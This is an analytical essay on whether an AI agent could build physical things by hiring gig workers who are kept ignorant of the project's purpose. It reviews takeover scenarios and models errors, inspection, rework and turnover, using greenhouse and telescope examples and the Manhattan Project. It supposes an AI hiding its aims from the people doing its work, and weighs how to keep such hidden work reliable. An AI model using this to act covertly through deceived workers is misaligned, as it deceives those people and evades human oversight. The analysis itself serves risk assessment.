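# Coordination and quality-control costs of running a physical project through unwitting gig workers

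## The claim that an AI could work through people who do not know the plan

A recurring scenario in writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence is that an AI system carries out a physical project by hiring people over the internet. The system has no body, but it has money and can write messages that read like ordinary business. It divides the project into small jobs, finds a stranger for each, pays on delivery and sends the result on to the next stranger. Each worker sees only their own job, so none of them knows the whole plan.

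An old doubt about AI risk is how software could do anything in the physical world without robots. One answer is that an AI could hire people who do not know the plan. Whether this is a good answer depends on how well a project goes when the workers do not know what they are working on. Much can go wrong even in a project as familiar as fitting a kitchen, where everyone involved knows the goal.

Suppose an AI agent, an AI system that acts towards a goal with little human supervision, sets out to give a school a telescope but may not tell anyone that the thing is a telescope. A simple reflecting telescope has a curved mirror at the bottom of a tube, a small flat mirror near the top that turns the light sideways, and an eyepiece over a hole in the tube's side. The AI hires one person to polish the curved mirror, another to cut and drill the tube, and a carpenter to build the mount. Dividing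 a project into pieces that different workers can do separately is called task decomposition. Economists would call the AI the principal, the party that wants the work done, and the workers its agents, the parties that do the work on the principal's behalf.

The people in this example are unwitting workers, who do a paid task without knowing the purpose of the project it serves. This is separate from whether they know who employs them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) makes the same distinction in its account of RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. According to the paper, workers there cannot see whether a human or a program employs them, and some may also have little idea what their job is for. Suppose a program orders a telescope mount from a carpenter. The quality of the mount depends little on who pays her and a great deal on whether she knows what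 it is. If she thinks a retired teacher ordered it, she can still use everything she knows about telescopes. If the order is for a plywood box with plastic pads at four marked points, she cannot, even if she knows that a program hired her.

Human organisations that keep secrets usually have a core of people who know the project's purpose and supervise those who do not. In the pure form of the AI scenario, no human knows the purpose, so the AI has to supervise the workers itself, by message.

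### Who has claimed it

The best-known version of this claim is part of one sentence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's edition of *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky first published in 2022. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do all kinds of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with any reasonable channel of influence on the world would not have difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure. In his illustration, the system bribes or persuades someone with "no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to do one piece of laboratory work, and then machinery the system designed takes over. The next item on the list also mentions paying a human for that step.

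This version needs almost no coordination because it involves one helper doing one job. Yudkowsky specifies only that the helper is wrong about the employer, and doesn't say what the helper believes the work is for. All the difficulty is in the design, which must be so good that a short job by someone who cannot judge the result is enough. Yudkowsky does expect that kind of competence, and argues elsewhere in the list that a system able to solve engineering problems this hard must do so without vast numbers of failed attempts, because that many failures would be impractical. But his argument covers only the AI's own mistakes, and the helper can make mistakes too. The example also doesn't show how a larger workforce would perform if one short job were not enough.

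Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a broader case the same year in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AIs could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, even without superhuman intelligence. On his simplified figures, training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and earn money by research and trading. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who have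 only the internet to work with.

Most of Karnofsky's helpers are not strictly unwitting. His AIs win them over by manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later, and some would know a good deal about what they had joined. He uses the word "unwitting" once, in the appendix, as an alternative to "allied" in a sentence about people who would manufacture robots. He does not discuss how often the helpers would make mistakes or what it would take to supervise them. But with the 300 million AI copies he assumes, a project that hired a thousand people could assign each of them a full-time AI manager and use only a tiny fraction of the copies.

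In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper from April, Krook (2026) asks who bears criminal responsibility when an AI agent plans an offence and hires people on platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork to do the physical parts. He calls these workers "taskers". English law has long recognised the "innocent agent", someone who is unknowingly used to commit a crime, and Krook argues that a tasker's liability would depend on what the tasker knew. He works through five scenarios, considering the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker in each. Of the twenty outcomes, he finds one in which a party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party escapes liability.

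Krook never asks whether the taskers might do the work badly. He comes closest in two passing remarks. He notes that in heist films the original plan almost always fails and the mastermind has to think of another, and he expects AI agents to begin with simple plans and move to complicated ones as the systems improve. The failures he analyses are on the machine's side, such as misread instructions, hallucinations and unpredictable interactions among AI agents. He writes that the technology would slow to a crawl if a human had to review every decision of an AI agent, but he doesn't consider what would happen to the agent's plan if it had to review every piece of human work. This omission is reasonable in a paper about liability, since the gap in responsibility that worries him opens when harm has already occurred, but it means the paper is not evidence that the method works.

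### A dispute that stops short of the question

A 2025 report from RAND, an American policy research institute, examined the related question of whether AI could conceivably cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, one of the three researchers, writes in *Scientific American*'s *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to carry on without human support, and the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

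Vermeer treats persuading helpers and staying hidden as a single requirement, but the two conflict because a helper who knows more can help better and also give more away. This conflict is half of an argument about cost, but Vermeer does not pursue it or discuss how well uninformed helpers would work.

Nor do his critics. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns of such risks, replied on the forum LessWrong with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and "simply hire people to do any necessary tasks." The word "simply" assumes that hiring people would be enough, which a sceptic would dispute. The Observatory concedes that the scenario is speculative, and adds that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. That may be right for takeover as a whole, but it seems too pessimistic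 about hired labour, because organisations have run projects with uninformed workers before and some of the costs are on record.

It is unclear how much of the physical work RAND thought hired people could do. In The Sociable's summary of the report, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the AI needs either human assistance or generally capable robots for physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory understood the same scenario to require the robots. Both readings could be partly right if people could do the early steps but robots had to take over once no people were left to hire.

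### The objection in full

None of these five writers or groups sets out the strongest case against the strategy, so a critic has to assemble it from economics. It starts with the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when the agent's interests or knowledge differ from the principal's and the principal cannot fully observe the work. When the difference is in knowledge, the principal can ordinarily fix it with almost no effort by telling the agent what the work is for, but an AI that relies on unwitting workers has given up that option.

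In the telescope project, suppose the polished mirror has a focal length of 1,200 millimetres instead of the planned 1,000, as can happen with handmade mirrors. The driller follows the drawing and puts the eyepiece hole where a 1,000-millimetre mirror would need it, so the finished telescope will not focus. A driller who knew he was making a telescope would have measured the mirror first. Or suppose the plan omits the bracket that holds the small flat mirror. Someone who knew they were assembling a telescope would call to ask about the leftover mirror, but someone assembling "item 7" would have no reason to ask and would ship it incomplete. Or suppose the shop runs out of matt black paint for the inside of the tube and the painter uses gloss black instead. Gloss works on most objects, but inside a telescope it reflects stray light and washes out the image, and a painter who doesn't know what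 the tube is for can't foresee that.

Workers on an ordinary project routinely correct bad instructions, notice missing pieces and improvise around shortages, though no contract mentions it. If they don't know the goal, the principal has to foresee each of these cases and write instructions for it. Some skills, such as polishing a mirror, can't be fully written down because they depend on tacit knowledge that people acquire by practice or by working with others.

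Inspection is of limited help, because the inspector does not know the purpose either. An AI without a body cannot look at the tube itself, so it must ask for photographs or hire someone to check it. An inspector can confirm that the hole is where the drawing puts it, but he cannot tell that the drawing no longer fits the mirror. Krook, who argues that hired people would serve as an AI's senses, imagines an AI asking a tasker whether some food smells bad before delivering it. That check would work very well because the tasker knows that it is food and that somebody is going to eat it.

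A further difficulty is that a conscientious driller might ask what the hole is for. The AI would have to reveal part of the plan to answer honestly, and evading the question would leave the fault uncorrected.

Machinists routinely cut parts from drawings without knowing what the parts are for, and the parts fit. But a good drawing usually exists because people who knew the purpose worked through many earlier failures. The objection about coordination and quality control is therefore weak against a mature design made of standard components and much stronger against something nobody has built before.

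Another reply follows from Karnofsky's numbers. If managers cost next to nothing, the AI can attend to every worker constantly and foresee much more than a human manager would. Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"* reports that Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, imagined a "really scary future" in which people wear earphones and camera glasses while an AI tells them what to do. Bricken was speaking of AIs that can do everything except physical work, not of hidden purposes, and his colleague Douglas added that this was not necessarily what AIs would want. Still, an AI watching through the glasses could spot the missing bracket itself, so it would matter less that the worker could not. But it would not feel the drag of the polishing tool under the worker's hand, and how much skilled work can be directed this way would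 have to be tested.

### Buying tasks, joining them, and paying for it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an AI can buy single tasks from people, whether it can combine the results into something that works, and whether it can do so at a cost and speed it could accept.

Krook's evidence is about buying. An AI agent with a payment card or an account on a labour platform can message workers, fill in forms and send the money, and he takes RentAHuman as proof that somebody can build a market for this. His only argument about joining is that an AI agent which hires people with particular skills can create a team. Our school's AI could hire an excellent optician, driller and carpenter and still end up with the telescope that does not focus. Yudkowsky's illustration avoids the joining problem because it includes only one human task. When the Existential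 Risk Observatory writes that an AI could "simply hire people", it assumes that the answer to all three questions is yes.

How hard it is to join the workers' output depends on the project. If an AI wants a photograph of every bus stop in a city, it may need thousands of workers, but their tasks are independent. A blurred picture spoils only one entry in the collection, and anyone can see the blur. A demanding project has many interdependent steps, some of them skilled, and one undetected fault can spoil the whole. The telescope is a small project of this kind, and the projects in the takeover scenarios would be very large ones. Even small chances of error at each step compound over a long chain. Success at photographing bus stops, even thousands of them, is therefore poor evidence that an AI could get a telescope built this way.

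How much waste is tolerable depends on the principal. A firm gives up when the waste exceeds the profit, but an AI with plenty of money and no shareholders might put up with far more. In a comment under the LessWrong post, a defender of its argument points out that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plan. Before then, every extra month and every botched attempt gives somebody another chance to wonder what the work is for. Waste and delay could therefore rule out the strategy for a demanding project that has to stay hidden and finish within a year, but leave it open for an easy project or for a principal that can fail in public and start again.

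## How errors, delays, checking and turnover add up

How often a whole project would fail depends on how often workers make mistakes, how many of those mistakes someone catches, and what it takes to redo the work. It can't be judged from a single mishap, such as an eyepiece hole in the wrong place. Economists built models of most of this to explain ordinary firms, but the arithmetic is simple enough to try on a small project.

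Suppose an AI agent wants a greenhouse built in a school garden before winter. Building it takes 50 steps, from levelling the ground to hanging the door, and each step depends on the ones before it. The AI hires a stranger online for each step and tells none of them what the larger project is. In practice the glazier would guess, but this example assumes he doesn't.

### Effort that the principal cannot see

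The drawing for step 3 shows concrete footings 45 centimetres deep. The man who takes the job digs down only 20 centimetres, pours the concrete and goes home early. No one looking at the finished footings from above can tell that they are too shallow.

Economists call this hidden action, and it is the core of the principal-agent problem. Bengt Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a principal who sees only the result, which depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. If she could watch the effort, she could pay for the right amount and refuse to pay for less. Since she can't, she has to tie the pay to the result, and the agent then carries risks he does not control. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. With the numbers Holmstrom picks, the best contract that pays by running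 time alone gets half the effort the owner would get if she could watch.

The natural remedy is monitoring. Holmstrom thinks full observation is usually impossible or far too expensive, but he proves that partial observation also helps. Any signal that gives information about effort beyond what the result reveals can make both sides better off, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. In the repairman's case, it helps just to learn whether the part that failed was one he looks after. An AI principal can benefit from this because it can collect photographs, time stamps and delivery records very cheaply. Holmstrom points out that the proof does not establish how much better off anyone will be. He also notes that a principal with a precise test and heavy penalties can get the right effort by testing only very rarely. But the man who dug the footings faces a light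 penalty, since he risks only one fee and a bad rating. Rare tests would also leave honest mistakes uncorrected.

Secrecy also rules out contracts that hold back part of the payment until the finished project has proved sound. A builder who takes on a whole greenhouse can agree to wait for some of his money until it has stood through a winter. A worker hired only to lay the footings can't agree to that, because he doesn't know there is a greenhouse. Even if he did, his fee would depend on the work of 49 strangers. So the AI has to pay for each step separately, based on what it can observe of that step.

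Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that paying workers for the parts of a job that are easy to measure can draw their effort away from the other parts. If a factory pays by the piece and cannot measure quality, workers will make more pieces, but worse ones. Critics of paying teachers by test scores likewise argue that teachers will drop whatever the tests leave out. In the greenhouse, suppose the AI pays the glazier for every pane that looks clean and straight in a photograph. He then has a reason to fit as many panes as he can and rush the sealant behind them. A higher rate per pane strengthens that incentive.

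In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives on the other parts should be. The best contract can be a flat wage even when some of the work can be measured well. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which suits a principal who is dividing up the project anyway. But the worker who applies the sealant would still be paid a flat fee, and no photograph could show whether the work was good. Employers can use non-financial instruments, such as limiting what else people may do in working hours, but someone who hires a stranger for an afternoon has few of these. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from pay alone to the many such instruments that firms use.

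### Fifty chances to go wrong

Willing workers make mistakes too. The usual model of such mistakes comes from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The theory is named after a kind of seal in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it was destroyed because that one kind of seal malfunctioned at the launch temperature.

Kremer gives each worker a quality q, the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. With n tasks, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Because the qualities are multiplied, halving q in just two tasks cuts output by three quarters, however good the other workers are. Extra workers don't make up for low quality either; two mediocre chefs, for example, can't replace a good one.

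Suppose the chance p that a stranger does a greenhouse step properly is 0.8. I made up that figure for the example, though researchers have measured error rates among crowd workers. If one bad step ruins the greenhouse and nobody checks the work, the chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Using a perfect worker for one of the steps would raise it to about 1 in 56,000.

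The 1 in 70,000 chance of success assumes that nobody notices and fixes mistakes, so it doesn't show that the AI's plan is hopeless. Kremer remarks that splitting a job between people need not add mistakes, since there is no reason for two people, one putting on the bolt and the other the nut, to go wrong more often than one person doing both. A single builder who did all 50 steps with the same error rate and never checked his work would have the same 1 in 70,000 chance. Amateurs manage to put up greenhouses every summer because they see when the frame is crooked and take it apart again.

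The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the project. If one careless worker does five of the steps, his mistakes will cluster, so the chance that all 50 steps are sound is somewhat higher than the multiplication implies. Some mistakes also do only minor damage, such as a scratched pane in a greenhouse. Kremer's q can represent these partial losses, but for a demanding project it is right to assume that any mistake ruins the whole.

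The number of steps is partly a choice. In Kremer's model, firms whose workers make more mistakes pick simpler products. The AI could similarly buy a greenhouse kit with ten steps left to do, which would raise the chance of success without checking to 11%. It could also do some of the steps itself. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies production in which an AI can carry out runs of neighbouring steps. It finds that a firm may do best to give the AI a step that people do better, if the step is part of such a run. The AI would presumably do the greenhouse's design, ordering and scheduling itself, as one run. But it still needs people for the physical work, and it can't buy a kit for something nobody has built before.

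### Doing the failed work again

The strongest objection to the 1 in 70,000 figure is that failed work can be repeated. If the AI detects that a step has gone wrong, it can reject the result and hire another gig worker.

How well this works depends on the detection rate d, the share of faulty results that a check catches. Take 100 attempts at a step, with p at 0.8 and d at 0.9. Eighty attempts are sound and 20 are faulty. The check catches 18 of the faulty ones and lets two through, so 80 of the 82 accepted results are sound, or 97.6%. In general, an accepted step is sound with probability

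p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

and the whole greenhouse is sound with that probability raised to the 50th power. Each step takes 1 / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)) attempts on average. Two assumptions are behind both formulas: the check always accepts sound work, and a failed step can be done again without harm to anything else.

The chance of a sound greenhouse is then as follows for workers who succeed 50%, 80%, and 95% of the time.

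| Detection rate d | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no checks) | under 0.001% | 0.001% | 8% |
| 0.5 | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 29% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 88% | 97% |

For workers with p at 0.8, good checking turns a project that is almost certain to fail into one that will probably succeed, with few extra jobs. The AI pays for an average of 1.11 attempts per step when d is 0.5 and 1.25 when d is 0.99. The higher figure means about 62 jobs instead of 50. The checking itself is a separate cost, and businesses that have put AI agents in charge of people are starting to learn how large it is.

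The table also shows why the detection rate matters more in practice than the workers' reliability. Workers who fail half the time, behind a check that catches 99% of faults, produce a sound greenhouse more than twice as often as workers who fail one time in 20 behind a check that catches half. The odds that an accepted step is faulty are ((1 − p)/p) × (1 − d), so halving the share of faults that the check misses does about as much good as halving the workers' error rate. But a better check might go from missing one fault in two to missing one in a hundred, while few employers could cut their workers' error rate fiftyfold. Missed faults also do more damage, because they ruin the greenhouse, while a caught fault only costs one more fee.

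In *How to Count to One Thousand*, Sobel (1992) imagines someone counting a thousand one-dollar bills who sometimes loses count and has to start over. If she sets the bills aside in piles of 25, she has to recount one pile at most. Sobel shows that with the best pile size, the average time per bill hardly increases with the size of the job, even from a thousand bills to a million. The paper formalizes Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, in which the one who assembles small units first finishes more watches because an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. On this account, a project's length is not an obstacle in itself. But Sobel assumes that people know when they have made a mistake, and he says that dividing up the task may not help at all when they don't.

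The assumption that checks always accept sound work matters less than it seems to. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which two people must both approve a project with organisations in which either can approve it alone. Requiring both approvals means rejecting more good projects but accepting fewer bad ones. That is clearly the better choice for the greenhouse, because throwing away a good footing does much less harm than building on a bad one. If an inspector passes 90% of sound work and catches 90% of faults, the greenhouse succeeds 25% of the time, at 1.35 attempts a step. If two such inspectors must both approve, and they err independently, it succeeds 86% of the time, at 1.54 attempts a step.

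The condition about independence is harder to meet. Two inspectors who look at the same photograph will tend to miss the same things.

### When the instructions are wrong

Suppose the AI's drawing leaves no gap between the glass and the metal frame. On the first hot day, both will expand and the panes will crack. As with the telescope's misplaced eyepiece hole, an inspector who has only the drawing will pass the work. Even if he rejected a pane, the next cutter would follow the same drawing and repeat the error.

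Repetition can't fix errors in the instructions themselves. If each of the 50 instructions has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and checking work against them can't raise the project's chance of success above that. With the excellent check from the table, the combined chance of success is about 32%.

A test of the finished greenhouse would reveal the fault, and the AI could then correct the drawing and start again. This is sensible for a greenhouse, but less so when the finished product is expensive or the first failure is public.

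People who know what they are building can catch such faults much earlier, and armies have a doctrine for this. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), describes the commander's intent as a statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. It lets subordinates act towards that result without further orders, even when the plan fails. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, likewise says that subordinates need the intent so they can depart from the plan when something unforeseen happens and still serve their commanders' aims.

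Step 41 in building the greenhouse is to fit a hinged panel in the roof, and the hinge arrives broken. A worker who knew the panel was there to keep the plants from overheating in July would wait for another hinge instead of screwing the panel shut.

The glass cutter could similarly catch errors in the drawing. Suppose workers who know the purpose would catch half of the wrong instructions. Then 1% of all instructions would remain wrong, and the ceiling on success would rise from 36% to 61%. If they caught nine in ten, it would rise to 90%. Nobody has measured these shares for greenhouses, but the calculation shows how much a sentence about the purpose could raise the ceiling.

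A greenhouse project is less fluid than a battle, but even a tightly planned one can require initiative. According to the U.S. Army manual, operations in which many units must closely synchronize their actions, such as air assaults, require more detailed coordination and more central control. The manual adds that even then, subordinates must use their initiative when existing orders no longer make sense. A project with 50 dependent steps has many points where that could happen.

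Another objection, which the manual quotes from the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, is that a commander who keeps intervening in person takes on other people's work until he can no longer do all of it. Karnofsky's AI, with a full-time manager for every worker, would have enough attention to avoid this. But the manual also argues that the people on the spot often understand the situation best, and adding managers doesn't change that. A thousand AI managers who have never seen the broken hinge will know no more about it than one, although a good camera might help them all.

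The doctrine sets out what experienced officers think should work, which isn't proof that it does, and they admit that practice falls short. The Marine Corps Association's article is about the trouble commanders have writing a clear intent. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, conceded that many soldiers found the approach "confusing or insincere".

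### Faults that no photograph shows

Once the concrete is in the trench, the AI can't determine the footing's depth by inspecting it again. If one fault in ten is hidden in this way, inspections can catch at most 90% of faults, and the greenhouse succeeds at most 29% of the time when the workers are right 80% of the time.

The AI can ask for a photograph of the open trench with a ruler in it before anyone pours the concrete. But it has to think of this in advance, and do the same for every other fault that a later step will cover up. A builder who stays on site all week doesn't need to predict which moments will matter.

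### Failures that cost more than one step

The formulas also assume that a failed step requires only one more attempt, but recovering from a failure often takes more than that. If a worker drops the finished roof while lifting it into place, the AI has to buy new glass and repeat every step that went into the roof.

Sobel's paper gives the average number of attempts needed to finish a run of n steps when any failure destroys the whole run: (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ). Suppose the check is now perfect, so the finished greenhouse is certain to be sound, and p is still 0.8. The number of attempts needed for all 50 steps then depends on how much one failure destroys.

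| What a failure destroys | Attempts needed for 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Only the failed step | 63 |
| The current run of 5 steps | 103 |
| The current run of 10 steps | 208 |
| The current run of 25 steps | about 2,600 |
| Everything so far | about 350,000 |

Repeating work is therefore an inexpensive remedy when a project divides into small pieces, as a greenhouse near the top of the table does. It is ruinously expensive when the project can't be divided, as with casting something in one piece or keeping a delicate culture alive for weeks, which would be lower in the table. Better detection would not help, because the figures are already based on perfect detection.

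Sobel and Kremer both conclude that the most accurate workers belong at the end of a sequence, where a mistake destroys the most earlier work. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. This is awkward for the AI because the project's purpose is also hardest to conceal at the end, when a worker fitting the last panes of a greenhouse can see what the building is.

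### Waiting for ten deliveries

Ten items, including the glass, bolts, sealant and a ladder, have to be on site the day the frame goes up, and each comes from a different person. If each person is on time 90% of the time, all ten will be on time only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). On most such days, the crew will be waiting for someone.

The AI could order everything twice from separate suppliers. The chance that at least one of each pair is on time is 99%, so all ten things are there on 90% of days, for twice the money. Sobel calls this sort of duplication wasteful, since the second worker to turn up for a job contributes nothing, and he suspects that a jack-of-all-trades is cheaper. Suppose that one extra person can stand in for any single missing supplier and succeeds 90% of the time. This raises the chance of having all ten things from 35% to 70%, with one extra person instead of ten. But somebody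 who can do any of ten jobs needs to know a good deal about all of them, and will probably work out what they add up to. A principal that has to keep its workers from learning this may have to pay for duplicates instead.

Delays also add up along the sequence. If each attempt takes three days, from posting the job to accepting the result, the 62 attempts the greenhouse needs under the best check take about six months. A builder and two helpers who knew what they were doing could put one up in far less time, mainly because they would not stop after every step to hire someone.

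### People who leave

Turnover matters little when a worker's whole part in the project is one afternoon of digging. Extreme task decomposition helps here, since a replacement has little to learn. Turnover is a bigger problem for work that takes practice. Suppose the AI hires eight people for the skilled parts of the project and 10% of them leave each month. After six months, it can expect 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the original people to remain, and the chance that all eight remain is 0.6%. To keep the eight posts filled, it will have had to find and instruct about five newcomers.

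The AI can send a newcomer every written instruction and earlier message within seconds, which few human managers could do, but it can't pass on tacit knowledge. If a worker leaves after learning how hard she can press a pane into its bed before it cracks, her successor will break some glass while learning the same thing.

A newcomer who knows the project's purpose can at least inspect the half-built greenhouse, see that the door frame leans a little because the ground has settled, and cut the door to fit. If he knows only that he is to supply item 47, the door, he has to work from a drawing that still shows the frame as straight, so the door he makes may not fit.

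## The Manhattan Project, whose workers were not told what they were making

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was a far harder project than the imaginary greenhouse. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, which collects the project's history, only project officials and top scientists knew its real purpose. Its success shows that a demanding project is possible with a mostly uninformed workforce. But the people who ran it also left a record of the problems that the workers' ignorance caused and what they had to provide to make up for it.

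The contractors' workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to the personnel volume of the official history written by the Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge. Most of these people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated uranium, or at Hanford, Washington, which produced plutonium. Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb, barely shows on the employment chart.

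Many more people worked on the project over its lifetime than at any one time. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) uses another of the District's charts, which runs to the end of 1946, to count about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures. He estimates that the project had employed about half a million people by the end of the war, or one American in 250. The hire count may include some people more than once because they left and returned.

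### Who knew what

Higher-ranking people generally knew more. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk given long after the war, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people below them had no idea what they were doing. Skilled staff elsewhere could know what the material was but not what it was for. In *Prof. Albright's memoir of the Manhattan Project*, Albright describes joining a DuPont laboratory in Cleveland, where his supervisor showed him a piece of "T-metal" and told him it was uranium. He realized at once that the work concerned atomic energy, but nobody in Cleveland told him about a bomb, and he guessed that the energy was for tanks or boats.

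Even the recruiters did not know what the project was. Phil Gardner hired workers for Hanford across seven states, travelling more than 100,000 miles. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Phil Gardner's Interview*, he describes working nonstop to fill rising quotas for a project he knew nothing about.

The project's unwitting workers knew more than a stranger hired online to make "item 7", because they knew who employed them and that the work was for the war. Some also had a false explanation, such as a cover story at one Oak Ridge plant about a petrol catalyst that would let bombers fly further.

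### Operators and scientists at the same controls

Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who supervised the plants, worried that the Y-12 uranium plant might need hundreds or even thousands of PhDs to run it. Tennessee Eastman, which operated the plant, instead trained young women, most of them just out of high school, to watch meters and adjust dials. The National Park Service puts their number at 10,000. According to Wikipedia's *Calutron Girls*, one of them, Gladys Owens, remembered a manager saying he could train them to do what was needed but couldn't tell them what they were doing.

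ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes Nichols's account of telling Ernest Lawrence, the physicist whose laboratory had developed the process, that the women were producing more than Lawrence's PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but they checked the figures and Nichols was right. Lawrence said his men weren't trying, Nichols told him to make them try, and the women won. Nichols's explanation was that the women were "trained like soldiers", while the scientists could not resist investigating every minor fluctuation of the dials.

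This is Nichols's own recollection, and he was a party to the argument. The passage gives no output figures, so the size of the win is unknown. The Department of Energy tells the same story and adds that the women had a better touch with the dials, but it may be repeating Nichols.

If it happened much as he says, the contest shows that people can run a difficult machine very well without knowing what it is for. It is less clear that ignorance helped, because the women also differed from the scientists in training and habits, and nobody raced them against operators who had the same training and knew the purpose. The race also measured only output, and a scientist who loses an hour's production investigating a fluctuation may find something that improves production from then on.

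Nichols says that Lawrence's own team ran each new unit until they had found out how to operate it, and only then did Tennessee Eastman train the women on it. People who understood the machine had therefore tested an operator's instructions on the same unit before she received them. The National Park Service notes that when something went wrong, she was more likely to tell her supervisor than to try to fix it. Her dials showed a fault almost immediately, and someone in the building could deal with it, whereas the man who dug the greenhouse's shallow footings had no instrument to show him the mistake and no supervisor to tell.

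The women who did calculations by hand at Los Alamos are a similar case. One recalled that she asked no questions and knew only that the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly. Feynman needed to test a long calculation before the machines for it arrived, so he had each woman do one operation, such as adding or cubing, and pass a card to the next. This was much faster than having each person do every step, and it matched the speed he expected from the machines, although the women, unlike the machines, got tired.

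Task decomposition worked very well even though the workers did not know the purpose, but physicists had worked out the steps and the work was checked extensively. In one Los Alamos group, each woman checked her calculations twice and a supervisor then checked them again, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Few employers of gig workers would pay for three checks of every result. An AI could check calculations itself for almost nothing, but it could not check a weld that way.

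### Three problems in nine months, then nine in three

Feynman recalled that the army picked young men from all over the country for their engineering ability, put them in barracks at Los Alamos to run the calculating machines, and told them nothing. They punched cards with numbers they didn't understand, and finished three problems in nine months.

Feynman took over the group and decided that the men had to know what they were doing. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave the men a lecture. They were thrilled to learn that they were fighting a war. They also learned what the numbers meant, such as that a higher pressure meant a larger release of energy. Feynman says they began to improve the method, worked at night without supervision and invented several of the programs the group used. After the lecture, they did nine problems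 in three months.

That is a rise from one problem every three months to three a month, or nine times as many, which Feynman rounds up to nearly ten. But later in the same talk, he quotes a colleague, Robert Christy, as saying that the group is finishing nearly two problems a month, which would be nearly six times the original rate.

The group got a working manager as well as the lecture. Feynman's predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anybody, and by Feynman's account the whole system had broken down. The group also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours. If they ran three at once and finished three a month, each problem took about a month, compared with three months earlier. On those figures, running problems in parallel accounts for a factor of three, and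 the lecture, the new manager and practice together account for the other factor of three.

The lecture may deserve some credit for the coloured cards, since men who understood the calculation could have helped to think of them. Feynman says only that "we" figured it out, while the Department of Energy credits Feynman. Later controlled experiments with online workers are a better guide to the effect of an explanation alone.

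Another episode is more convincing because Feynman wasn't there. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had about a month to finish one calculation, and he was away for three days because his wife had died. He came back to find cards of three colours in the machines, though he had ordered the group to run a single problem. The men told him to get out and wait for an explanation.

The group had found a way to correct errors without stopping. A wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, then their neighbours in the cycle after that, and so on. Previously the group had gone back and repeated the work, but now they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error. It moved through the machines faster than the full deck of 50, so they could catch up with the full deck and replace the bad numbers. In Sobel's terms, they had reduced how much work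 one failure destroys. They did this without a manager and finished on time.

The trick required them to understand how the numbers depended on one another, but not strictly to know that the numbers described a bomb. Feynman's lecture covered both, as a good statement of commander's intent would, so his story doesn't show how much they were helped by understanding the work and how much by the excitement of knowing its purpose.

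### The boxes on both sides of the wall

Feynman's other story is about safety at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had been sending the plant written instructions for measuring its uranium, but the plant's staff never got the measurements right. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see for himself. The army objected because it wanted to keep information from leaving Los Alamos, but he went. While walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material like that too. They did, and they had no idea it could be dangerous.

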